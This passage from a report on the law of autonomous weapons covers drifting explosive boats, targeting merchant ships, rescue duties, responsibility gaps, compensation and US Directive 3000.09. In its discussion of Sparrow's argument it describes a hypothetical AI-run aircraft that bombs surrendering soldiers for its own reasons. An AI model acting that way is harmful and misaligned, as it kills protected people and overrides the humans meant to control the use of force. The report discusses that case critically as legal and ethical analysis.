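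An hour may be too long for a boat whose engine is still running. In that time, a mine in a one-knot current drifts one nautical mile, while a boat at 40 knots travels 40. The 1907 drafters could accept an hour partly because the mine would stay close to where its users had left it.

Autonomous boats create a different problem. Their users may intend to have no control after launch, so it is unclear when the one-hour limit starts. If it starts at launch, the boat can search only briefly. If the boat's own software counts as control, the hour may never start and the limit would protect nobody. *From technology to law* would start the hour when an autonomous boat loses contact with its headquarters, but that does not help if the boat was never meant to have contact. The torpedo rule is no easier to apply because, as Nasu and Letts point out, it is unclear when a self-guiding craft has missed.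 A boat that passes behind a frigate and turns round may be making a second attempt, or may have picked a different ship.

The 1907 rules were meant to stop the danger outlasting the attack. The best way to apply that principle to explosive boats would be to set time and area limits before launch, and require the boat to become harmless when it reaches either one. No treaty now explicitly requires this.

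### Boats found adrift and ashore

On 20 March 2026 an uncrewed boat washed up on a beach at Ünye, on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Turkish navy specialists found that it was still operational and carried a warhead, so they took it out to sea and blew it up, according to C4ISRNet's *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey* (2026). Daily Sabah's *2nd device in a week washed ashore in Türkiye's Ordu province* (2026) reports that Turkey's defence ministry believed the boat had drifted ashore after its engine failed. An American company, Sierra Nevada Corporation, made the boat, but that does not show who launched it.

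The Ünye boat is the clearest example of the danger that the 1907 rules address. It was no longer attacking anything but could still have killed people on the beach. Its users may not have broken the law, since the boat may have had a mechanism for making it harmless that failed. The case does show why a boat's ability to neutralise itself should be tested after engine failure as well as after loss of the radio link.

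Other boats have turned up along the same coast. A three-metre sea drone came ashore near Çatalca, in Istanbul province, in July 2024, according to Militarnyi's *An unknown naval drone was found off the coast of Turkey*. The New Arab's *Another drone on Turkey's beaches. A new Black Sea phenomenon?* reports others found off Trabzon and near Artvin in September and October 2025. In August 2026 a fisherman found one off Samsun, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, which cited Turkish media.

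In May 2026, fishermen on the Greek island of Lefkada, far from the Black Sea, found a boat in a coastal cave with its engine still running and towed it into port. Schrijver (2026), in *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean*, reports that analysts disagreed about the model but proposed only Ukrainian ones. According to Martin (2026), in *Greek minister says mystery drone from a 'foreign state'*, a Greek minister blamed a "foreign state" and said that the boat had been retrieved outside Greek territorial waters, which is hard to reconcile with its discovery in a cave on the Greek coast. The location matters legally because a weapon inside those waters without Greece's consent would violate Greek sovereignty.

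The boat that Romania destroyed in August 2026 may have been sent deliberately. The coast guard spotted it, loaded with explosives, a few hundred metres from an offshore gas platform where several hundred people were working. An F-16 disabled it with cannon fire and experts then blew it up, according to Ars Technica's *Fighter jets help destroy Russian drone boat near European offshore gas platform* (2026). Romania accused Russia of sending it there, but a boat that had lost its control link might have ended up in the same place. This is another reason to want boats that become harmless when nobody can direct them.

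These cases do not show how often explosive boats go astray, because nobody has published the number launched, some of the boats found may have carried cameras rather than explosives, and boats that sink far from shore leave no trace. Drifting mines have been a more common hazard. MarineLink reported that the Romanian navy had counted roughly 150 mines found and destroyed in the Black Sea since 2022.

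If the Ünye boat had been a warship, Turkey would in principle have needed the owner's permission to destroy it, though few governments would wait for permission with a live warhead on a beach. Classing such boats as weapons avoids this requirement.

### Telling a lawful target from a merchant ship

An enemy warship is a lawful target almost anywhere outside neutral waters, unless it has surrendered. Hospital ships and coastal rescue craft have special protection. Merchant ships are civilian, but they can lose their protection through what they do.

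As Nasu and Letts summarise the rule, a navy may attack an enemy merchant ship if the ship makes an effective contribution to military action, refuses an order to stop, or actively resists a search or capture. Neutral merchant ships have more protection. A navy may capture one that is carrying weapons to the enemy, but normally may attack it on that ground only if it clearly refuses to stop after a warning, or resists.

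Most of these tests concern a ship's behaviour or cargo, which software cannot work out from the shape of the hull. A tanker that ignores a radio call may be refusing to stop, or its radio may be broken. Navies traditionally settle doubts by sending people aboard to inspect the ship's papers and cargo. An explosive uncrewed boat carries no crew to board a ship, so it can only destroy the ship or leave it alone.

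Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a contribution to the war. The United States holds that a navy may attack trade that sustains the enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it, while many other states want a closer link to the fighting. According to Kraska, the Newport Manual concludes that the Nord Stream gas pipelines were lawful targets because they helped sustain Russia's war. The same tanker could therefore be a lawful target for one navy and a protected civilian ship for another, and better sensors would not resolve that disagreement.

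A commander cannot avoid these questions by declaring a zone and programming a boat to attack everything in it. According to the Newport Manual, Russia's exclusion zone in the northern Black Sea did not release it from the duty to spare civilian and neutral ships. *Russian drone attacks turn the Black Sea into the world's deadliest waterway* (Lister and Kourdi, 2026) reports that Russian drones hit at least a dozen merchant ships in the Black Sea in the weeks before November 2026. Russia wanted to restrict trade through Ukrainian ports, so better recognition software might not have protected those crews.

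The risk of a mistaken attack rises with the number of merchant ships a boat encounters. Suppose its software wrongly identifies 1% of merchant ships as warships, and its errors are independent. If the boat passes two merchant ships in the open ocean, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is about 2%. If it waits in a strait while 100 pass, the chance is about 63%. Nasu and Letts conclude that it would be unlawful to use autonomous craft to monitor a lane used by both civilian ships and enemy warships if the craft cannot direct their attacks only at military objectives.

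A strait also leaves little room for other errors. The shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz are about two nautical miles wide, which a boat at 40 knots crosses in three minutes. If it misses a warship, the next ship in its path may be a gas carrier. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* that an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian uncrewed boat in the strait in late November 2026, during efforts to clear magnetic mines.

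The open ocean has fewer ships that could be mistaken for the target, but the target is harder to find. A warship that sails at 20 knots for three hours could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 11,300 square nautical miles. A camera just above the waves sees only a small part of that area. A boat that searches for hours may find a ship its commander didn't know about, and the radio link she would need to check the target is hardest to maintain far from shore. An autonomous attack is easiest to justify when the target is a known warship, the search is short, and recent surveillance shows no other ships nearby.

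### Survivors in the water

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures, without delay after each engagement, to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. The ICRC explains that the convention protects merchant crews and sailors of the armed forces, and that Additional Protocol I extends similar protection to other civilians at sea.

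An explosive boat destroys itself when it attacks, so it cannot rescue survivors. That probably does not make it unlawful, since torpedoes and missiles cannot rescue people either. The attacking state must do what it can to rescue survivors by other means. It might send a ship or aircraft, if one can get there safely, or give their position to a rescue service or a neutral ship nearby.

Peacetime law offers a similar approach. Ships have a duty to help people in distress, and Fletcher and colleagues report that the United States thinks this duty can apply to uncrewed ships. Under a British code of practice, operators should do their best to inform the rescue authorities. Other states argue that a vessel with nobody aboard cannot help. The Corsair that picked up the F-16 pilot weakens that argument for reusable boats, but not for boats that have already exploded.

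To arrange a rescue, the attackers must know that they have hit a ship and where. The operator of a remotely piloted boat usually knows both from the video. If an autonomous boat has no link, its navy might learn of the attack only from the news, hours after the survivors went into the water. The navy could then argue that no earlier measures had been possible. This argument would be more convincing if it had a good reason for using a boat that could not report its position before it struck.

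A navy that sends several explosive boats also has to consider rescuers. A second boat may arrive when lifeboats and coastal rescue craft have gathered beside a burning warship. Unless someone can call off its attack, its software has to recognise legally protected vessels amid smoke and wreckage.

The rules are stricter for merchant ships. Under a 1936 treaty, the London Protocol, a warship may not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or resists a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather and sea are calm enough and there is land nearby or another vessel able to take people aboard. So if a merchant ship stops when ordered and has not otherwise lost its civilian protection, a navy that wants to sink it far out at sea with an explosive boat will also need another vessel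 with room for the crew.

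## Who is responsible when such a weapon kills the wrong people?

Some philosophers and campaigners conclude that autonomous weapons open a responsibility gap, meaning that they can cause a wrongful death for which no person can fairly be held responsible. If a pilot deliberately steers a munition into a bus, prosecutors can charge the pilot. But if software selected the bus, the commander can say that she sent the weapon to attack tanks, the engineers can say that they built what the army ordered, and the munition itself cannot be tried. Whether there is a gap depends partly on the kind of responsibility, because blaming someone, convicting them, demoting them and making their government pay compensation all require different proof.

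### The argument for a gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004. The best-known military version comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody gave a confused order. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge here. His argument runs as follows:

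1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Sparrow considers this the least respect we owe an enemy. He adds that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifiable suspects.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it will do things they could neither predict nor control.
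3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice without determining it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because holding it responsible would mean being able to punish it, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore wrong to send such a machine to war.

Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices that his commander does not control, but he does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. An army could decide to blame the commander for whatever the machine does. Sparrow thinks this would be unfair to the commander, though he also thinks the dead would be wronged if nobody were blamed. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

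*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, makes a legal case for banning autonomous weapons. Punishment, it argues, should deter further crimes and show victims that their lives counted, and the Geneva Conventions oblige states to prosecute the gravest violations. A crime requires both a criminal act and a guilty mind. A machine can commit the act but cannot have a guilty mind, and the people involved will usually lack the necessary intent or knowledge. Human Rights Watch concedes that a commander who used an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians would be guilty, but argues that in too many other cases nobody would be accountable.

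### Did the commander accept the risk?

One reply is that a commander who launches a weapon knowing it may go wrong accepts that risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target. Sparrow agrees for the weapons of his day. He surveys existing autonomous weapons, including LOCAAS, the American munition intended to hunt for vehicles, and concludes that they are still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. On that reasoning, a munition that compares a camera image with a target profile does not create a responsibility gap either, because it has no reasons of its own for attacking a lorry. Sparrow's argument is about machines with something like beliefs and aims, which loitering munitions do not need.

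The comparison with artillery has a weakness. Gunners know roughly how their shells scatter around the point they aim at. The commander of a searching munition needs similar knowledge, such as how often the software mistakes a grain lorry for an army truck in snow. If she has it and launches anyway, it is fair to hold her responsible for the result. Much of the blame moves to the maker if it hid a fault, or to whoever approved the software if the army never tested it. The remaining errors are those nobody could have foreseen with proper care. Every weapon has some, including a shell with a hidden crack. How many an autonomous weapon has depends on its software and testing, so nobody can work it out in advance from philosophy alone.

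*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, published in the same journal as Sparrow's article, goes further and rejects the idea that such weapons are wrong in principle, arguing that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption. If engineers wrote the rules and a commander chose when to apply them, it is odd to treat the machine's "decision" as separate from theirs. The point is less convincing for software that has learned its rules from data, because its makers may not know what those rules are.

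Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It answers the objection that blaming the commander is unfair, because she would have volunteered. A defence minister who had signed such a promise would struggle to deny responsibility for a massacre, and might have to resign. But a criminal court convicts people for what they did and knew, so the promise would not put the minister in prison. Governments might also treat the signature as a formality and launch the weapons more freely.

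Several people can also share responsibility. The programmer who ignored a failed test, the officer who approved the weapon for use in towns and the commander who let it search for two hours may all deserve some blame for one death. This is often the most accurate account of what went wrong, including in piloted strikes. But it also lets each person blame the others, as Human Rights Watch expects programmers and operators to do.

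### Whom do people blame?

For *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous system morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. They also strongly wanted wrongdoing to be punished, a desire that a real responsibility gap would frustrate.

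Sparrow finds it hard to take the idea of blaming machines seriously, but many people apparently do, though they could be mistaken. Worryingly, they seem to have shifted some of the blame from people to the machine. This result may not apply to a simple munition that confuses two lorries, since the machine in Sparrow's story invites blame by acting deliberately and for reasons.

In an earlier survey experiment, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon was involved, and also blamed its designers and programmers.

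*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), a survey experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka with a large sample of Americans, tested whether people oppose autonomous weapons because they worry about accidents, about who would be responsible for them, or about the indignity of being killed by a machine. Beliefs about how often the weapons err, compared with human-operated ones, made a significant difference to opposition. The evidence on dignity was limited, and responsibility did not stand out as accidents did. The responsibility gap may therefore trouble philosophers and lawyers more than it troubles the public. However, all three experiments used imagined strikes, and a judge deciding a real case might reason quite differently.

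### What a war crimes court must prove

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines the two crimes most relevant here. One is intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects. The other is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge, so the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

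Someone who programs an autonomous munition to attack buses is clearly guilty of these crimes, even if she didn't know which bus it would hit, because she intended the attack and used the weapon to carry it out. A commander who sends a munition towards tanks after reasonable checks, and then learns that it struck a bus, is just as clearly innocent of them.

The dispute is about a commander who foresees harm to civilians but doesn't intend it. Suppose she knows that each launch has a 10% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, hopes it won't happen, and launches anyway. She has foreseen a harm and accepted the risk, which lawyers call recklessness or, in a closely related form, *dolus eventualis*. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), Article 30 excludes both, and the ICC reaffirmed this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader.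 However, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo, that "wilfully" attacking civilians can include doing so recklessly. Ukraine's criminal code also treats knowingly accepting a foreseen harm as a form of intent, so she could be convicted in Ukraine but acquitted at the ICC for the same launch.

Repeated launches make the standard harder to apply. If the errors are independent, an officer who orders 50 such launches can be 99.5% sure that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). A court would find a modest risk if it looked at each launch separately, but near certainty if it looked at the whole order. Even near certainty would not prove the crime by itself, because the law allows some incidental harm, and knowing that some shots will go wrong is different from aiming at civilians.

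Accepting recklessness would close only part of the gap. *New publication*, the Asser Institute's notice about an article by Marta Bo, a lawyer at the institute in The Hague, explains that even lower forms of intent would not cover most situations in which people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people know. An operator is reckless only if they are aware of the risk, and one who trusts the software's label on a vehicle may never have realised there was a risk.

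A supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon dive on a bus and does not veto the attack has only failed to act, unlike a pilot who flies into the bus. A second notice from the Asser Institute, also headed *New publication*, describes Bo's work on whether that failure could be a war crime. Criminal law sometimes treats a failure to act like an act, but Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) suggests that this applies only to crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines the relevant crimes partly by death or serious injury, but the Rome Statute punishes directing an attack whatever the result, which makes the supervisor harder to convict. The same rule makes it easier to convict someone who launches a weapon at a target she knows is unlawful, since the prosecutor need not show that it hit anything.

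### Can a munition be a subordinate?

A commander can also be guilty of crimes she did not order. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes her responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if the crimes resulted from her failure to control those forces properly, she knew or should have known about the crimes, and she did not take the necessary and reasonable steps open to her to prevent or punish them.

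Human Rights Watch applies the doctrine of command responsibility to an autonomous weapon by treating the weapon as a subordinate soldier, and finds that the doctrine fails in four ways. The weapon has no criminal intent, so it has committed no crime for which its commander could answer. The commander may have had no warning. She cannot punish a machine, and may be unable to stop one that acts too fast or has lost its communications link. For the same reasons, she may lack effective control over it.

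These are good reasons not to call a munition a subordinate, but the doctrine can apply without treating it as one, because the soldiers who programmed and launched it are the commander's subordinates. If they use munitions to attack civilians, and she should have known, Article 28 applies to her just as it would if they had used rifles. The doctrine does not cover a strike in which the soldiers were merely careless or made no mistake, because then nobody under her command has committed a war crime.

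Under the Rome Statute, a commander may be liable with less warning than Human Rights Watch suggests. Human Rights Watch relies on the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which required that the commander had received some alarming information, but the statute's "should have known" standard in Article 28 seems to cover a commander who negligently failed to find out. Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice about that robot only, or about every robot with the same programming. Munitions with identical software share the same faults, so notice should surely extend to all of them, provided the commander learns what the first one hit.

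### Discipline without a crime

Armies can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. American military law, for example, makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence. An officer could be punished for giving a munition the wrong search area, ignoring a time limit or using the munition in weather it was not approved for.

Past strikes carried out by people suggest how far anyone is held to account. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. American investigators concluded that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban, and that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none of them. It disciplined nobody after the 2021 strike in Kabul.

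So a human at the controls does not guarantee that anyone is held accountable for a mistake. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller uses human failings like these to defend autonomous weapons. Bo (2025) replies in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that accountability gaps are not inevitable, whether or not AI caused the mistake. The Kunduz attack partly supports both arguments. The gap existed without autonomy, but the law could have been stricter about the mistakes that led to the attack. The fact that older weapons also leave victims without justice is a poor defence of a new one.

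A person can be disciplined only for failing to perform a duty she had. If nobody was ordered to check that the software suits the local traffic, nobody disobeyed an order by not checking. The ICRC (2023) called on states to set out who should do what, when and where in developing and using an autonomous weapon. This would make it easier to find the person at fault later, and might also get the check done.

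### Suing the maker

A maker could be criminally responsible if it deliberately built a weapon to kill civilians. More often, victims would have to sue for damages, and Human Rights Watch argues that they would probably lose even in the United States, where the law is unusually favorable to plaintiffs.

American courts protect a military contractor from liability if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the maker did not hide a danger it knew about. This protection is weaker for a standard product that the army buys off the shelf, as it might buy a cheap drone. Another rule bars claims that arise from combat. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. When relatives sued, the courts dismissed their claims against the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system.

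Even without these protections, the victims would have to prove a defect. A civilian's death does not prove that the software was defective, because it may have worked as designed while the army used it in the wrong place. The relatives of the grain merchant would need experts to test the software, and a comparable weapon to show that a safer design was feasible. Piloted weapons rarely raise this issue, because the pilot's decision usually explains the strike better than a fault in the drone.

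Component makers, such as Nvidia for the Molniya drones, are further removed from the attack. A computer that correctly runs someone else's targeting software isn't defective in any ordinary sense. Victims could argue instead that the company was careless about who bought its products. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians brought such claims in Texas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser over chips in Russian weapons. Those claims do not depend on whether a person or a program chose the target.

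### What the state owes

A state can owe compensation, though it cannot be imprisoned, and it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI report by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), explains that a claimant must establish that someone breached one of the state's international obligations and that this person's conduct is attributable to the state.

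Attribution is the easier part of establishing a state's responsibility. The conduct of a state's armed forces counts as the state's own, even if soldiers exceed their orders. A private software developer's conduct also counts as the state's if the developer worked on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. No one has to identify which officer or engineer was at fault, which is the difficulty in criminal cases.

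A breach is harder to establish. The law of state responsibility does not itself require fault, but the rule the state is accused of breaking may. If the rule of distinction forbids only deliberate or careless attacks on civilians, a state whose commander took proper care has broken no rule when the munition hits a bus. The United States holds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts involving their autonomous weapons and for the resulting harm, including when a weapon malfunctions. Because the Swiss wording still refers to "unlawful acts", the two states may disagree mostly about when a malfunction makes an attack unlawful.

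States are therefore responsible for what the machine does only when it breaches the law, so it is too simple to reply to Sparrow that they answer for everything it does. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that military AI raises no unique issues for state responsibility, even if it does for individuals. That seems right, since a pilot's honest mistake raises the same question about fault. States may also be responsible for failures long before the strike, such as skipping a required legal review or not training the crew. Bo and colleagues note that other states rarely pursue such failures unless they led to a more serious violation.

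Treaty law requires a state that violates the laws of war to pay compensation where the case demands it, but victims have few places to claim it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that states keep their immunity in foreign courts even for claims about serious violations. Victims usually need their own government to take up the case. Iran did this after the *Vincennes* incident, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

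Compensation from the state only partly answers Sparrow's complaint, because he wanted someone to take responsibility for the decision to kill, and a payment does not identify anyone responsible. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats state and individual responsibility as complementary, so having one is no reason to give up the other.

### Rebecca Crootof's "war torts"

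In a 2016 article, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposed holding states accountable for such serious violations as "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim damages without a criminal conviction. Crootof compared her proposal to how industrial accidents shaped modern tort law, when courts had to deal with machines that injured people although nobody meant any harm.

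Her 2022 article *War Torts* went much further, proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, whatever the weapon. Under that scheme, the family of a man killed by a loitering munition would have to show which state's attack killed him, but not that the weapon was autonomous, the commander reckless or the software defective. The scheme would also give armies a financial reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes.

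Human Rights Watch had already objected to no-fault compensation for autonomous weapons, because it punishes nobody and so does not give victims justice. This is a good argument against relying on war torts alone, but a weak one against using them alongside criminal trials, because many victims now get neither a trial nor any money. The bigger obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay for harm that is currently lawful. A rich state might also come to treat the payments as the price of careless attacks.

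### Zaporizhzhia, with and without a pilot

According to Ukrainian investigators, people chose the fuel station in Zaporizhzhia and let the drone's software pick the exact target. Suppose instead that a pilot had flown the drone by video link towards the station's propane tanks, failed to get round the same building and killed the same three people.

In both versions, a court would first consider whether the fuel station was a lawful target. If it was civilian, and the people who chose it knew that, they may have committed a war crime by directing the attack there, even though the drone missed. If they had good evidence that it supplied army vehicles, it may have been a lawful target, and the court would then ask whether they knew the harm to customers and passers-by would be clearly excessive. The public record does not show what they knew. The ICC could hear such a case because Ukraine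 accepts its jurisdiction over war crimes on its territory, but Russia is not a member and is unlikely to hand anyone over.

| Route | With a pilot | With self-targeting software | Where the answers part |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime in choosing the station | Depends on what those who chose it knew | The same | They don't |
| War crime in continuing the attack | Possible, if the pilot saw that it was unlawful and flew on | Nobody saw the approach, so nobody knowingly continued | Completely |
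| Command responsibility | Could rest on a crime by the planners or the pilot | Could rest only on a crime by those who planned, programmed or launched it | One possible offender fewer |
| Military discipline | Careless planning or careless flying | Careless planning, testing or programming | The fault lies earlier |
| Maker's liability | Unlikely unless the controls failed | The failure to avoid the building might be a defect | A possible claim, but a hard one |
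| State responsibility | Russia answers if the attack broke the law | The same, with more room to plead malfunction | Only over malfunction |
| War torts, if they existed | Russia would pay | Russia would pay | They don't |

Piloted and autonomous drones differ most in who can be held responsible for the last seconds before the explosion. Tetiana Bubynets was running away when the drone exploded. A pilot might have seen her and turned aside, seen her and continued, or noticed her too late, and the legal consequences of each would be very different. Because software was guiding the drone, nobody could have committed a crime in those seconds or decided to spare her.

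Otherwise the gap is narrow, because people had picked the station. It would be wider if the Russians had ordered the drone to search the city for army fuel trucks and the software had attacked a civilian station instead. A pilot who made that choice could be questioned and perhaps convicted. Without a pilot, prosecutors would have to rely on the search order and evidence of what the crew knew about the software's errors, so the case would again depend on the dispute over recklessness.

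The families' compensation may not depend on the pilot. The UN General Assembly declared in 2022 that Russia must make reparation for the damage its invasion caused. If a strike is part of an unlawful invasion, the families do not also have to prove that it broke the rules on targeting. They can file claims with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, an international body in The Hague that records claims but does not pay them. States signed a convention in December 2025 to create a commission that would assess the claims, but Russia has not agreed to provide the money.

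### Who holds the evidence

Most of these routes depend on what somebody knew, and a piloted strike leaves good evidence of that. The video shows what was on the pilot's screen, and often for how long. Her radio conversations may show that a commander ordered her to continue, or that she believed the target vehicle was carrying troops. The other side may also have a copy of the video, since both armies in Ukraine intercept unencrypted video from enemy drones. Radio signals can also help investigators work out where the pilot was and which unit she belonged to. However, the video does not prove what she understood. She may not have noticed a person who appears as a few grey pixels.

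Investigators had no such signals from the Zaporizhzhia drone. If Ukrainian officials are right about what its computer held, a prosecutor could use the terrain images and targeting code to show that people had prepared the drone to reach a particular place and attack a particular kind of object. This would be weaker evidence of anyone's guilt, because it does not show who approved the plan or why that person thought the station was a lawful target.

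The Russian armed forces and the drone's developers presumably hold the records that could answer those questions: the launch order, the mission settings, the intelligence about the station, the test results and any reports of earlier errors. Victims would have to ask the side that attacked them for these records, and Human Rights Watch expects governments to refuse such requests by calling the technology a state secret. Secrecy may also prevent a crew that checked everything properly from proving it.

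Autonomous weapons could in principle leave better records than people do. Bo and colleagues point out that digital logs might help investigators trace a strike to particular decisions, although the logs are harder to interpret if nobody can explain how the software works. A log could record which object the software detected, the confidence score it assigned and which version was running, whereas a pilot can forget what she saw or lie about it. But the log is of little use if the only copy is on the weapon, which is destroyed in the strike.

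The army can keep a copy of the software and settings before each launch, which investigators could then test on images of the attack site. The ICRC appeal calls this kind of traceability critical to regulating autonomous weapons. The copy has to be exact, because a later version may no longer make the mistake. If engineers overwrite the old software to correct the fault, they may prevent another wrongful attack but also erase the best evidence of what caused the first.

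## What oversight do governments require of their own forces?

The United States has published unusually detailed rules for its own autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before the armed forces can use them, and designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The rules do not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike. Britain's published policy is looser. For China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel, outsiders often have only an official's statement about what the armed forces may do.

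### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The American rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes an American paper from 2018 that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

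According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require control of the weapon in flight. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search a valley for army trucks for ten minutes, with good reason to think that no civilians are there. By choosing the weapon, the valley and the time limit, she may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires, although nobody approved the strike on a particular truck. The directive would also allow the Pentagon to require an operator with a veto when the same munition flies over a town.

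The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. A munition without a radio link cannot get that input, so it would have to break off by itself.

Supporters and critics of the directive tend to agree that it restricts little. Supporters told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the new version clarified the approval process without adding major limits on development. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic complained that it could make development easier. Both views are plausible, because the directive explains how weapon developers can get approval.

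### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition does so before fielding.

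Before development, reviewers check whether the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check whether testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, whether lawyers have reviewed it, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

The table applies the directive to some typical weapons.

| Weapon | Does it need senior approval? |
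|---|---|
| Munition that an operator steers by hand all the way | No, and the directive probably does not cover it at all |
| Munition with terminal guidance towards a truck the operator has marked | No, but it must pass tests and a legal review |
| Munition that searches for army trucks and attacks one by itself | Yes |
| Munition with both of those modes | Yes |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that protects a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack | No, if it targets only equipment |
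| Supervised autonomous weapon that protects an uncrewed boat | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Explosive boat that searches for warships and attacks one by itself | Yes |
| Sea mine | No, because the directive excludes mines |

There is also an exemption for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers weapons that the Pentagon does not intend to work autonomously in any mode. Bode and Watts suspected that many loitering munitions have a latent ability to find and strike targets by themselves. Such a munition might avoid senior review if the Pentagon planned to use it only with an operator choosing targets. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon beyond what its approval allows, but this helps only if they obey.

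An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. For example, a munition approved to attack radars would need a new review before the Pentagon could use it against trucks. As in Article 36 reviews, it is harder to judge whether a software update is a substantial change. The Pentagon itself decides which changes are substantial.

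The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply. However, an army losing its piloted drones to jamming could easily claim an urgent need, and would have little time to test a replacement.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Testers must examine the weapon against an enemy who adapts, and must check after later changes that its safety features still work. Officials must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but need not eliminate all risk, which is sensible because a weapon that never attacked would be useless. But officials must decide whether mistaking one in 100 civilian vehicles for a target is acceptable, or only one in 10,000.

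### The revision due in September 2026

In its June memorandum, the White House set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without announcing it. American law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, but this does not guarantee that the public will hear about it.

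The memorandum also requires annual reviews of the directive. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews could keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen them.

The memorandum attributes the military's slow adoption of AI to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a munition without a communications link during its flight, so it could meet this definition only if corrective action includes fixing the software for the next munition.

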